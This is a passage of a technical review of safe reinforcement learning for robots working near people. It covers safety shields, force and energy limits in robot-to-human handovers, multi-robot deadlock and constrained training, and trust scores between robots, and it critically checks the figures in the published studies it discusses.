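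In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to reach a target near a person who replayed recorded movements. Each method had five training runs of a million steps. With the shield alone, the arm made an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both kinds of substitution, replacement and projection, reduced the 2.5% to about 0.25%. At ten actions a second, stops would go from one every 4 seconds to one every 40. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it slightly. Constrained training did not produce a policy that did the task well with few stops, even after extensive tuning.

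For a simple simulated vehicle among obstacles, by contrast, projection greatly reduced the number of stops, but replacement's random search often failed to find a safe action. A fixed penalty for each stop was hard to set on one of these tasks. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while 0.1 taught the vehicle to avoid the shield above all else and ruined its performance.

The method therefore answers much of the objection, but the researchers counted stops and did not ask anyone how the motion felt. They report smoother movement on a physical arm in a video demonstration. Random substitutes could still bother people, since participants in the study by Tusseyeva and colleagues felt safer when an arm followed a fixed path than when it kept replanning. At the bench, projection may be the better choice even if it is a little slower.

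### Excessive caution

A filter that prepares for the worst possible movement can stop the arm most of the time, as the simple stopping zone did, with only 6.8% progress. The SARA shield reached 92.6%, so this problem is avoidable, at least for an arm that is allowed to touch people gently.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a robot trained with a safety filter can still learn the best policy that respects the safety constraint. But if the filter blocks safe actions, the robot loses whatever those actions would have gained.

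An engineer can also make a filter less cautious by assuming that people will help to avoid a collision. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, did this for simulated vehicles. They assumed that a driver who can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash will at least brake gently, perhaps while steering. Before each action, the filter calculates every position the two vehicles could reach if the robot took that action and both then braked. If they could still collide, the robot brakes immediately instead. The engineer can choose a different emergency action for the robot, such as pulling over on a motorway or clearing a junction before stopping.

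The researchers combined this shield with a controller that drove straight for its goal and ignored people. They tested it on merging, crossing a junction and turning across traffic, and compared it with a hand-built planner that predicted the other driver's path and avoided collisions. With simulated drivers, the shielded vehicle never crashed in 100 runs of each task and was much faster than the planner.

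Then 18 people drove the other vehicle with a keyboard. The researchers told them to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded vehicle was still faster than the planner but somewhat less safe, though it was much safer than the same controller without a shield. The researchers had chosen the most aggressive shield settings that were safe with simulated drivers, and real drivers did not always behave as those settings assumed. They suggest more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers.

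This assumption would suit the handover arm poorly, because a worker who wants a bracket reaches towards the gripper, whereas a driver has good reason to brake near another vehicle. The SARA shield's assumptions suit the bench better because they hold whichever way the hand moves, as long as the hand does not strike the arm at speed.

### When sensing fails

A filter that has the wrong position for the worker can approve an action that causes a collision. If the sensors report that they have lost the worker, no new plan can pass the filter, so the arm executes its stored stop. A camera that reports a wrong position with no sign of a fault is more dangerous.

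The SARA experiments used a motion-tracking system, which is impractical in most factories. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with cameras and a network that predicts how a person will move over the next 0.4 seconds. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, but such estimates can be too low. The researchers corrected them using *conformal prediction*. They compared the network's errors with its estimated uncertainty on recordings it had not been trained on, and calculated how much to enlarge the predicted regions to contain 99.99% of the true positions.

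The resulting regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than regions computed by assuming movement at up to 2 m/s in any direction, so the arm could work closer to people. On new recordings, the true position of a joint fell outside these regions 1.6 times in 10,000, slightly more often than intended.

A separate monitor checks for images and movements unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the system uses its previous prediction instead of the doubtful measurement, so the arm does not stop at every brief glitch. The system accepts a new prediction only after three good images in a row. This reduced invalid predictions by 24%, but the 99.99% calibration does not cover reused predictions.

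A prediction error is harmful only if the arm then hits somebody. To estimate how often that would happen, the researchers took the failed predictions and placed the person at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times. This produced four dangerous contacts. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures would occur at most 0.95 times per million hours, which is below the limit of one that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. The more cautious prediction, based on a speed of 2 m/s, used larger regions and had a lower bound of 0.16 per million hours.

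The result depends heavily on the test conditions. The simulated person was in the arm's path for only 2.3 minutes of each hour. If the worker at the bench spent 30 minutes of each hour there and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be about 12 failures per million hours, well above the usual limit. The test recordings came from a single person, and the researchers removed movements faster than 2 m/s, which the shield's guarantee does not cover. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present, so it does not yet handle a colleague who walks up to the bench.

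In trials with a physical arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it. But the researchers say the failure rate alone would not qualify the system for certification. The system has a single chain of sensing and computing with no backup, and they have yet to guarantee that its predictions arrive on time. The median prediction took 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm. The handover arm would need an independent sensor that can stop it when the cameras are wrong, and a shield that allows for the prediction delay.

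## A worked case: taking a small object from a person's hand

Researchers at the University of Glasgow trained a robot arm to pick screws and other small objects from a person's open palm. Their study, *ContactRL*, appeared in December 2025. It covers the work from the reward function to trials with people, so an engineer can check whether each step supports the next. The gripper has to come very close to the skin and will often touch it, so the robot works by power and force limiting.

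At each step, the policy receives nine numbers: the position of the gripper, the position of the hand and the velocity of the gripper, each in three directions. It then moves the gripper a short distance. The force on the hand affects the reward but is not one of the nine numbers, so the policy cannot detect contact and reduce the force in response. It has to learn an approach that is gentle from the start. An episode ends when the robot grasps the object, or after 150 steps.

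### A flat hand and a limit of 50 newtons

The simulated hand is a flat plate with a mass of 0.5 kg. Its position changes between episodes, but it never flinches, reaches up or closes its fingers. The researchers argue that the simulation can closely match a real hand if its mass and friction are accurate, but the force of an impact also depends on stiffness. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the standard's contact limits in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. In their model, the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so a hand four times as stiff receives twice the force at the same speed. The simulated forces are therefore useful for comparing policies, but they don't predict the force on a real palm.

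The limit is 50 newtons (N), about the weight of a 5 kg object. The researchers cite two papers for it. *Modeling contact forces during human-robot interactions for performing activities of daily living* (2023) recorded forces during hair brushing, face wiping and shaving. *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human-Robot Collisions* (Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann, 2023) modelled the force a robot exerts when it pinches a body part. Neither paper is about how much force a palm can tolerate.

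Even so, the number is conservative. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) gives the ISO/TS 15066 limits for the back of the hand as 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the contact limits unchanged.

### Four reward terms

The reward in *ContactRL* adds up four terms:

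- **Reach:** the robot loses points in proportion to its distance from the hand and gains 500 points on contact.
- **Force:** on contact, the robot receives 50 minus the force in newtons. The final version doubles this term.
- **Jerk:** this term is meant to penalise abrupt changes in the length of the robot's steps.
- **Proximity:** the robot earns points for long steps, but fewer as it nears the hand, so it has less reason to hurry at the end.

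The published formula adds the jerk term instead of subtracting it. An engineer who copied it as printed would reward the robot for abrupt motion. The researchers have released their code, so readers can check the sign there.

The formula for force has one case for contacts below the limit and another for contacts above it, but both simplify to 50 minus the force. Nothing special happens at 50 N. If the robot collects the contact terms once, a contact with force F earns

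$$ 500 + 2\,(50 - F) = 600 - 2F $$

points, leaving out the two smaller terms. A contact at 10 N earns 580 points, and a contact at 60 N, which breaks the limit, still earns 480. The score falls to zero only at 300 N.

Delay also reduces the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the hand one step later takes away about 1% of those 580 points, or 5.8 points, which is as much as an extra 2.9 N of force takes away.

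This design does have the advantage that the robot loses two points for every newton of contact force, whereas a penalty that started at 50 N would treat contacts of 10 N and 49 N the same. This probably helps to explain why the trained policy usually touched the hand much more gently than the limit required.

### What each term changed

The researchers trained five versions with different weights and ran each for 1,000 simulated episodes. With the reach term alone, the force exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs. Adding the force term cut this to 13% without slowing the robot. Doubling the weight on force made the robot too cautious. Adding the jerk term made its speed more consistent, but it still approached the hand too abruptly. With all four terms, the violation rate was 0.2%, the median peak force was below 10 N, and the robot finished faster than the other safe versions.

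Between the 13% and 0.2% results, the weight on force doubled and the jerk and proximity terms were added, so the force term accounts for only part of the improvement. An engineer who wants gentle contact should also shape the speed of the approach.

### The comparison with constrained training

The researchers compared their policy with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and with SAC-Lagrangian, which applies the Lagrangian method to soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that also trained their own policy. These are the results for 1,000 simulated episodes:

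| Method | Success | Average time | Average force | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ContactRL* | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N | 1 | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N | 7 | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N | 1 | 0.20% |

SAC-Lagrangian broke the limit no more often than the new method, but the new method completed the task more often, faster and more smoothly.

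Some of these figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the success rate as 87.7%, which is probably a typing error. The violation rates are harder to explain, since one violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1%, not 0.20%, and seven are 0.7%, not 2.41%. Dividing each count by its rate gives 500 episodes for the new method and about 290 for CPO. The counts are also very small. If the two methods were equally safe and each ran for 1,000 episodes, eight violations would split at least as unevenly as seven to one about 7% of the time.

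It is also unclear whether the baselines had a fair chance. The researchers tried several combinations of reward terms for their own method, but they give no cost limits, multiplier settings or amount of training for the baselines. A very strict cost limit can keep the robot away from the hand altogether. The amount of training matters because CPO, which learns only from fresh episodes, usually needs many more than SAC, which reuses old ones. The researchers also write that every method received force readings as input, but the nine numbers they list for their own policy include none.

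A fair test would give every method the same amount of training and tuning and run the constrained methods at several cost limits. Until somebody does that, the low success rates of CPO and SAC-Lagrangian are weak evidence against constrained training.

### An energy limit that works as a speed limit

The learned policy could not guarantee safety by itself, so the researchers added a safety filter for use on the real robot. The filter first smooths the policy's commands to remove rapid jitter. It then limits the kinetic energy of the gripper to 0.30 joules (J), assuming a moving mass of 0.93 kg. The highest speed it allows is

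$$ v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2E_{\max}}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.30}{0.93}}\approx 0.80\ \text{m/s} $$

If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter scales the command down to 0.80 m/s and keeps its direction. The researchers derive this rule from a control barrier function, but in operation it just limits the commanded speed.

The mass of 0.93 kg is doubtful. The researchers describe it as the mass of the arm and gripper together, but Robotiq's *Specifications* (2019) list the gripper alone at 925 g, and the arm weighs another 11.2 kg. As Zanella and colleagues point out, the standard's estimate also adds the payload to half the moving mass of the arm. If 10 kg of the arm moves, half of that plus the gripper is 5.93 kg, and the energy at 0.80 m/s is 1.9 J, more than six times the stated limit.

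Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter that avoids this problem. It calculates the energy of the whole arm from the measured speeds of its joints, and brakes the joints when the energy gets too close to the limit. They tested it on a physical arm with seven joints. They also showed that if a person pushes the arm along and the filter does not account for the push, the energy can settle above the limit. The excess equals the power of the push divided by the filter's gain. With a push of 2 watts and a gain of 10 per second, the excess is 0.2 J.

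### From energy to force

The researchers state that their energy limit "implicitly bounds the maximum achievable contact force" and so keeps it below 50 N. They reason, correctly, that force depends on how quickly momentum changes. But an energy limit does not determine how long the gripper takes to stop, which also depends on how stiff the hand is. A mass of 0.93 kg moving at 0.80 m/s must take at least 15 milliseconds to stop if the average force is to stay below 50 N.

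The standard treats the hand as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that is compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores an energy of ½kx². Combining the two gives

$$ E=\frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F=\sqrt{2kE} $$

Svarny and colleagues give the standard's stiffness for the hand as 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. If the hand is resting on a table and cannot move away, all 0.30 J goes into compressing it. The peak force is √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30), or about 212 N, more than four times the limit. In this model, the gripper stops in under 6 milliseconds.

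Real palms are softer than the standard's value. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) point out in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that nobody had checked the standard's stiffness values by experiment. Using data from impact tests on volunteers, they found a palm stiffness of 15.5 N/mm up to about 99 N, and 52 N/mm above that. With their values, the force on a held hand is 96 N.

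A hand that is free to move receives a lower peak force than a held hand. The table compares the two at 0.80 m/s, using the standard's effective mass of 0.6 kg for the free hand.

| Moving mass | Hand | Standard's stiffness | Measured palm stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg (gripper only) | free | 133 N | 60 N |
| 0.93 kg (gripper only) | held | 212 N | 96 N |
| 5.93 kg (with arm) | free | 162 N | 74 N |
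| 5.93 kg (with arm) | held | 536 N | 419 N |

Every value is above 50 N, but all but two are within the standard's limit of 280 N for brief contact with the back of the hand, so a collision at full speed would not necessarily injure anyone. The two exceptions, for a held hand and the heavier mass, also exceed the 360 N that Behrens and Zimmermann list as the limit for a brief, blunt impact on the palm.

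This model assumes that the collision happens along one line, that the skin is an undamped spring, and that nothing in the robot bends. These assumptions tend to make the calculated force too high. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots and found that in some cases a robot could move up to four times as fast as the standard's formula allows and stay within the force limits. If the formula overestimated the force by the same factor here, the actual force would be 53 N, not 212 N.

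The model also assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact, which makes the calculated force too low. According to Herbster and colleagues, when a robot pinches a body part, its controller keeps driving the motors to maintain the commanded speed, so the force rises until it crosses a threshold and the robot begins to brake. A gripper that moves at only 0.05 m/s and takes 0.1 s to react would travel another 5 mm, producing 375 N with the standard's stiffness or about 78 N with the measured stiffness. Its kinetic energy at that speed is about 0.001 J, far too little to trigger the filter.

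To keep an impact on a held hand below 50 N with the standard's stiffness, the energy limit would have to be 0.017 J instead of 0.30 J. That allows a speed of 0.19 m/s if only the gripper's mass is counted, and about 0.07 m/s if the arm's mass is included. The robot could move faster until it came near the hand. Soft padding would also help. Svarny and colleagues describe a protective pad with a stiffness of 3 N/mm that can compress by 16 mm. With such a pad in front of the gripper, 0.30 J produces only 42 N in the same model. However, 16 mm of padding on the fingertips would make it very hard for the robot to pick up a screw.

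A robot can also check the possible impact force before it moves. In *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Liu and Althoff model the robot and the human hand as one system and fit the model to real collisions. Their method predicts the impact forces that could occur and keeps a failsafe manoeuvre ready. This is a much better basis for guaranteeing a force limit than a speed limit with an assumed mass.

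### 360 handovers

Twelve healthy people took part in the trials on the physical robot. The researchers placed five different objects in each person's palm at two positions, and the robot took each object three times from each position, for a total of 360 handovers. The highest recorded force was below 10 N in every handover, below 7 N in 95% of them, and below 3 N in most. The cylinder and the screw led to the highest forces and the cube to the lowest.

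These are good results, and no recorded force came near the limit. Estimating the risk of rare accidents from 360 handovers without a violation requires statistics. The trials also left several things untested.

The safety filter was on in every handover. The researchers compared the policy with and without the filter only in simulation, so the trials do not show how the policy behaves alone. They also do not show that the filter kept the forces low, since by the calculation above it permits much harder impacts. The low forces more likely came from a slow final approach, soft palms and careful participants.

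The researchers had told participants to be cautious, and some helped the robot complete the pickup by making small adjustments by hand. In 30 separate reaching tests, the gripper ended within 1 cm of its target only half the time, and its average error along one axis was 4.2 cm. A worker who is looking elsewhere, or whose hand is resting on the bench, would not compensate for such errors. The study gives no success rate for the 360 handovers, so it is not known how many depended on participants' help.

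The force readings are also constrained by the wrist sensor. Universal Robots (2023), which makes the arm, gives the sensor a range of 30 N and an accuracy of 3.5 N. A reading of 10 N could therefore mean 13.5 N, which is still well below the limit, but the sensor is not rated to measure a force of 50 N. It also sits between the arm and the gripper, so in a sharp impact, part of the force on the hand goes into stopping the gripper and never reaches the sensor. An engineer could avoid both problems by running the robot against an instrument that imitates a hand, like the one Svarny and colleagues used, which measures up to 500 N. The engineer could then also safely switch the filter off or hold the "hand" in place.

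Force is also a poor measure of how much a small, hard object could hurt someone. If the gripper presses a screw into the palm with 10 N and the screw touches only 5 mm² of skin, the pressure is the same as 200 N spread over a square centimetre. The researchers did not measure the contact area.

The analysis is also inconsistent about the number of participants. The statistical test of how objects and positions affected the force has published degrees of freedom of 28 and 7, which correspond to eight participants. With twelve, they would be 44 and 11. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy, which affects the comparison between objects more than the finding that every force stayed below 10 N.

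The researchers did not measure trust or ask participants whether they felt safe. They describe the forces as within "human comfort limits", but they infer this from the force readings and leave people's own judgements to future work. They also suggest that forces differed between participants partly because some were comfortable with firmer contact, which a short questionnaire after each set of handovers could have tested. Without one, the data cannot distinguish a participant who was afraid of the gripper but held still from one who was at ease.

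## When several robots share the space

The calculations so far involve one moving robot and one person. At the bench, the sorting robot also reaches over the tray, with its own policy and stopping distance. So whether an action by the handover arm is safe depends on what the sorting robot does next.

Suppose two robots drive straight at each other at 1 m/s, and each can brake at 2 m/s². Each needs v²/2a = 0.25 m to stop. If both treat the other as stationary and brake when the gap is 0.25 m, each covers half the gap and they collide while each is still moving at 0.71 m/s. To avoid colliding, they must start braking when the gap is at least 0.5 m, or 0.7 m if both take 0.1 s to react.

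One remedy is to let each robot use at most half the gap g for stopping. Its stopping distance v²/2a must then stay below g/2, which limits its speed to

$$ v \le \sqrt{a\,g} $$

At a gap of 0.5 m, this allows exactly 1 m/s. The robots don't need to exchange messages, but both have to follow the rule. If one starts to brake at 0.5 m and the other waits until the gap is 0.25 m, they then need a combined 0.38 m to stop, so they collide. A robot that cannot rely on the other to brake has to start braking at 0.75 m to have stopped by the time the other hits it.

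### Deadlock

The half-gap rule can also cause deadlock. When robots meet head-on in an aisle too narrow for passing, the permitted speed falls to zero as the gap closes, and they stop face to face. Backing up would be safe, but a typical safety filter executes the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes, so the robot stands still as long as the policy proposes going forward. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* that such filters can be short-sighted and cause deadlocks because they minimise only the immediate change to the action.

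In simulations for *FORMULA* (2026), four robots stalled in front of an intersection because their safety limits conflicted with the goal of staying in formation. After the researchers added a rule that detects this conflict and temporarily shifts the robots' target positions, all four crossed safely.

A controller can also prevent the stall in advance. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) presents one for warehouse robots whose corridors cross. At most one robot may be in the conflict zone at a time, and the size of the zone depends on the robots' stopping distances. A central computer chooses all the accelerations together. It keeps them close to each robot's desired acceleration, but adds a term that favours lower acceleration for the robot that should yield. This term takes effect before any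 safety limit does, so the yielding robot slows down early. Giving more weight to one robot's desired acceleration would not achieve this, because every robot can have its desired acceleration until a safety limit takes effect.

The yielding preference does not determine the order in which the robots cross. The researchers derived conditions on the preferences and on the robots' default controllers that rule out deadlock, which they define as every robot standing still when none has crossed the zone. Their controller does not use reinforcement learning, and they tested it in simulation.

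### One controller or many

A central controller directs every robot, so it does not need to predict what any of them will do. *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy that moves up to eight arms, with 56 joints in total, to 40 target positions around shared obstacles. Any arm may go to any target. The policy sets the speed of every joint ten times a second.

The policy is a *graph neural network*, which represents each robot, target and obstacle as a node and the relative position of two nodes as a link. It learns once how one arm should avoid another and applies this to every pair of arms. The number of links between arms grows with the square of the number of arms, which is manageable for eight. With optimised placement, using eight arms instead of four cut the average time for 20 targets from about 7.5 to 4.5 seconds.

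The reward is the share of targets newly reached, minus a penalty for each arm whose commanded motion would cause a collision. The simulator then holds that arm still for a tenth of a second, so no collision occurs in training. A real arm cannot stop instantly. For the physical demonstration with four arms, the researchers trained the policy to keep a 1 cm margin, generated the whole plan in advance, and smoothed it before running it. The demonstration showed coordinated planning in a known workspace, but the arms did not react to anything unexpected, and no person took part.

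With local enforcement, each robot checks its own actions using what it can sense or receive from its neighbours. The fleet then doesn't depend on one computer and one network, and each robot solves a small problem instead of one that grows with the fleet. It is hard to find a safety measure that still works when neighbours come and go. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization* learns such a measure, called a *graph control barrier function*, from each robot's local observations.

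One method learns a function that predicts the worst future safety violation if the robots continue with their current policy. Each step leaves less future to consider, so the true value cannot rise while they follow that policy. It therefore meets the requirements for a barrier function, and the robots can learn it from experience without a model of their motion. Training improves task performance when the barrier condition holds and reduces the violation when it does not. In simulation, the method kept nearly 100% of robots safe with the same settings for every task. However, the network only approximates the true value, and the proof does not cover its errors.

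Central enforcement is simpler for two arms fixed to one bench, because one computer can read both sets of joints over a cable. A fleet of mobile robots that move in and out of radio contact also needs local checks.

### Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several policies train in the same environment and affect one another's results. Suppose the sorting robot has learned to leave the tray after 2 seconds, and the handover arm has learned to enter at 2.1 seconds. If an update makes the sorting robot stay until 2.3 seconds, the arm's policy becomes dangerous even though it hasn't changed.

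*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends constrained training to several robots that share one reward but have their own costs and limits. Its method, MACPO, updates the robots one at a time, in random order. Each robot's update takes account of the new policies of the robots before it and tightens its own cost limits to allow for how much those policies have changed. In theory, every round raises the return and keeps every cost within its limit. The practical version loses this guarantee because it relies on approximations and samples.

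They also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which gives each robot adjustable multipliers. It is simpler to run, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that it does not guarantee hard safety limits. Both methods brought safety costs close to zero in simulation, but in most tests the "agents" controlled different body parts of a single simulated animal. Only one task used two arms, which had to fit a peg into a hole.

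A shared penalty also discourages harmless behavior. If the sorting robot darts into the arm's path and they collide, penalizing both equally discourages the arm's ordinary motion too. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots pushing one load past an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but penalizing all three equally makes each less likely to continue what it was doing, and they get stuck.

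Their method assigns blame to each robot according to its influence. After each simulated episode, it calculates how strongly each robot's action at each moment affected the closest approach to the obstacle. Whenever the violation reaches a new maximum, the method gives each robot a cost proportional to its influence, scaled so that the average cost equals the increase in the violation. If the overlap with the obstacle grows by 6 cm and the influences are 4, 1 and 1, the robots receive costs of 12, 3 and 3 cm. The calculation ignores the direction of the influence, so a robot that pulled the load away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushed it closer.

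With one obstacle, the results over 500 starting positions and six training runs were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Kept the load clear | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

Dividing the blame made a large difference, but the best method still failed in nearly two thirds of attempts, and with three obstacles it succeeded in only 3.5%. All the tests were in simulation. The method also needs a simulator through which it can trace the effect of each action, which is harder to do when objects touch.

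### Drones that may never violate a limit

An engineer may want a limit of zero on collisions between robots, but this breaks the Lagrangian method described earlier. The measured cost can never fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never come down, and eventually it makes the updates so large that training becomes unstable.

Def-MARL, introduced by Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, replaces the multiplier with a budget for the task, such as a total time, which is given to the policy. Across many budgets, training reduces either the worst safety violation or the amount by which the task exceeds its budget, whichever is larger. In use, each robot looks for the smallest budget that it predicts to be safe. If the handover arm predicted a violation with a budget of four seconds and none with six, it would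 take the longer time.

They tested Def-MARL on small physical drones. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without coming too close to it. The comparison methods used *model predictive control*, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the drones' motion. Each method had 16 runs per task:

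| Controller | Corridor completed safely | Target task with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 16 | 16 |
| One central planner | 0 | 16 |
| One central planner, goals assigned in advance | 14 | not tested |
| A separate planner for each drone | 10 | 7 |

The separate planners planned as if every other drone would keep its current velocity. When a drone turned or slowed, drones came closer together than the safety distance, but none touched because the researchers had set that distance larger than the drones themselves. The central planner was safe but got stuck, typically sending only the nearest drone towards the goals. With Def-MARL, the drones learned to go through the corridor one at a time. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones.

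All 16 runs succeeded, but this is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. The researchers ran more tests in simulation, where between 97.9% and 99% of the robots completed a run without a violation in six tasks with three robots each. The method therefore does not reach its goal of zero violations. Its theory also leaves out sensor noise, disturbances and communication delays.

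### Three carriers and one load

None of these trials involved a person. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task that robots and a person might do together, carrying a large object through gates and corridors. Three carriers hold the object at different points, so each one's steps push or pull the other two.

Each robot proposes its own moves using a *decision tree*. The tree compares weighted sums of the robot's observations with thresholds to select a branch, and a simple formula at the end of that branch determines whether to move forwards, move sideways or turn. An engineer can follow the branches to see why the robot proposed a move. A safety filter on a central computer, based on control barrier functions, then takes all the robots' proposals and finds the closest set of moves to them that meets every limit.

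The researchers compared five versions in nine simulated scenarios. Collisions are the number of time steps with a collision per 1,000:

| Training | Success | Collisions | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Filter and team correction | 66.9% | 1.4 | 27.7% |
| Filter and proposal correction | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |
| Filter and both corrections (SAGE) | 71.0% | 0.5 | 20.8% |

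The filter alone cut collisions by 98.5%, but success fell by eight percentage points and the carriers dropped the load more than twice as often. If every drop counts as a failure, drops account for 37.4 percentage points of the 40.7% failure rate. A filter that corrects one carrier's step can pull the load away from another carrier.

The *proposal correction* deals with the problem, described earlier, that a policy has no reason to prefer a smaller proposal if the filter turns it and a larger one into the same action. During training, the correction replaces the hard limit with a soft pull towards it. For a single limit L and a proposal a above it, the result is

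$$ \bar a = \frac{a + \kappa L}{1+\kappa} $$

where κ is the strength of the pull. With a limit of 0.2 m and κ = 4, proposals of 0.5 m and 0.6 m become 0.26 m and 0.28 m, so a difference remains for the policy to learn from. Training adds random variation to these softened proposals, and the exact filter still decides what the robots execute.

With this correction, unsafe proposals fell by 48.8% during training, and the filter's changes became 85.2% smaller. Part of this benefit disappears after training, when the robots run without the correction. The trees' proposals were unsafe 21% of the time, compared with 29% for training with the filter alone, so the robots still need the filter.

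The *team correction* deals with three robots learning at once. The training algorithm limits how much each update can change an action's probability, for instance to 20%. If each of three robots makes its part of a joint movement 10% more likely, each stays within the limit, but the joint movement becomes about 33% more likely (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Each robot also calculates its update as if its partners' proposals were fixed, even though its own proposal affects how the filter changes theirs.

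The method therefore also calculates an update for the team as a whole and measures how far the separate updates differ from it. If the separate updates would not shrink this difference fast enough, the method adjusts them. The difference fell by 50.8%, so the separate updates agreed more closely with the team update, although the team update is only an estimate of a good direction.

Together, the corrections led to more success than the filter alone in all nine scenarios. The advantage over the unfiltered robots is less certain, averaging 3.7 points, with SAGE ahead in six scenarios and behind in three. The carriers still dropped the load more often than without a filter (20.8% compared with 16.0%). A table dropped near a person's feet is also a safety failure, but the collision count doesn't include it.

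### What the filter guarantees, and the trial with a person

The filter guarantees that the steps the robots take meet its limits only if some combination of steps can meet all the limits at once. For those limits to keep the robots safe, the filter's prediction of the next moment must also err on the side of caution. An engineer who knows the largest possible prediction error can add it to the safety margin. Without a known maximum error, the researchers do not claim that the robots stay safe, and some collisions remained in simulation.

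When a person replaces one of the carriers, the filter measures the person's movement, treats it as fixed, and can adjust only the robots. If the person stumbles, there may be no combination of robot steps that meets the limits. The filter adjusts the robots' steps and turns, while a separate controller moves their bodies, so the filter's guarantee does not cover a humanoid falling over.

In the physical tests, two Unitree G1 humanoids and one person carried a board in two formations, four times in each. A run took about two minutes. The smallest clearance from obstacles was 9.1 cm, and the board stayed within about 2 degrees of level 95% of the time. The researchers also show five other configurations, including one with an octagonal table.

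The physical trials show that the system can run on real humanoids with a human partner. They do not show that SAGE is safer than the filter alone, because the researchers report no physical trials of any other version. Even if all eight measured trials succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also do not report the contact force on the person or how safe the person felt.

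### How robots judge one another's reliability

The learning methods above train the robots together and rely on each one to keep running its trained policy. A worn brake or outdated software breaks that assumption, so a robot may also need to estimate how reliable its partner is.

The simplest estimate counts past messages. When the sorting robot announces that its gripper will stay clear of the tray, the arm's camera checks whether it does. After s true messages and f false ones, a common trust score is

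$$ T=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2} $$

Jøsang and Ismail used this formula in their beta reputation system of 2002. A new partner starts at 0.5, and one with 198 true messages out of 200 scores 0.985. The formula can also score behaviour, such as how often a robot ends up within 3 cm of where it was expected.

A long record makes the score slow to react. If the sorting robot's sensor fails and every later message is false, the score drops below 0.9 only after 20 messages. The usual remedy is to give older evidence less weight. If each new message reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, a partner with a long perfect record drops below 0.9 after two false messages. But its score can then never exceed 0.955, because the arm in effect relies on only 20 messages.

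The arm needs enough distance to brake even when its partner has a high reliability score. In a shift with 500 messages, a partner with a reliability of 0.985 would send seven or eight false ones on average. The arm can use the score to decide whether waiting is worthwhile, but its safety filter should still allow for false messages.

Robots can also weight one another's reports by trust when they make a shared decision. Suppose three robots estimate the distance to the worker's hand as 0.40, 0.42 and 0.90 m, and the third has a faulty sensor. The plain average is 0.57 m, which is dangerously high. The average falls to 0.43 m if the reports are weighted by trust scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. But if the third robot's sensor has only just failed, its trust score is still 0.95 and the weighted average is 0.57 m again.

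Discarding extreme reports protects against a sudden fault. To withstand F faulty members, the group drops the F highest and F lowest values, which requires at least 2F + 1 reports. In the example, this leaves 0.42 m. Whatever the third robot reports, the result stays between the other two robots' estimates of 0.40 and 0.42 m. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a version of this rule succeeds in networks where each member hears from only some of the others. The rule fails if one faulty computer can pose as several robots, so members also need a way to prove their identity.

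When two robots at a bench disagree about how far away a person's hand is, there is no majority to settle it. They can both act on the shorter estimate. A single faulty robot can then stop the work, but it cannot make them treat the hand as farther away than the other robot measures. An independent sensor would let them identify which robot is wrong.

These calculations are counting and voting rules rather than reinforcement learning, which makes them easy to check. An engineer can feed the resulting score to a learned policy as one more observation, so that the arm learns to wait longer for an unreliable partner. Training then has to include partners that fail, because otherwise the training data will contain no low scores.

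## Estimating a person's trust and planning with it

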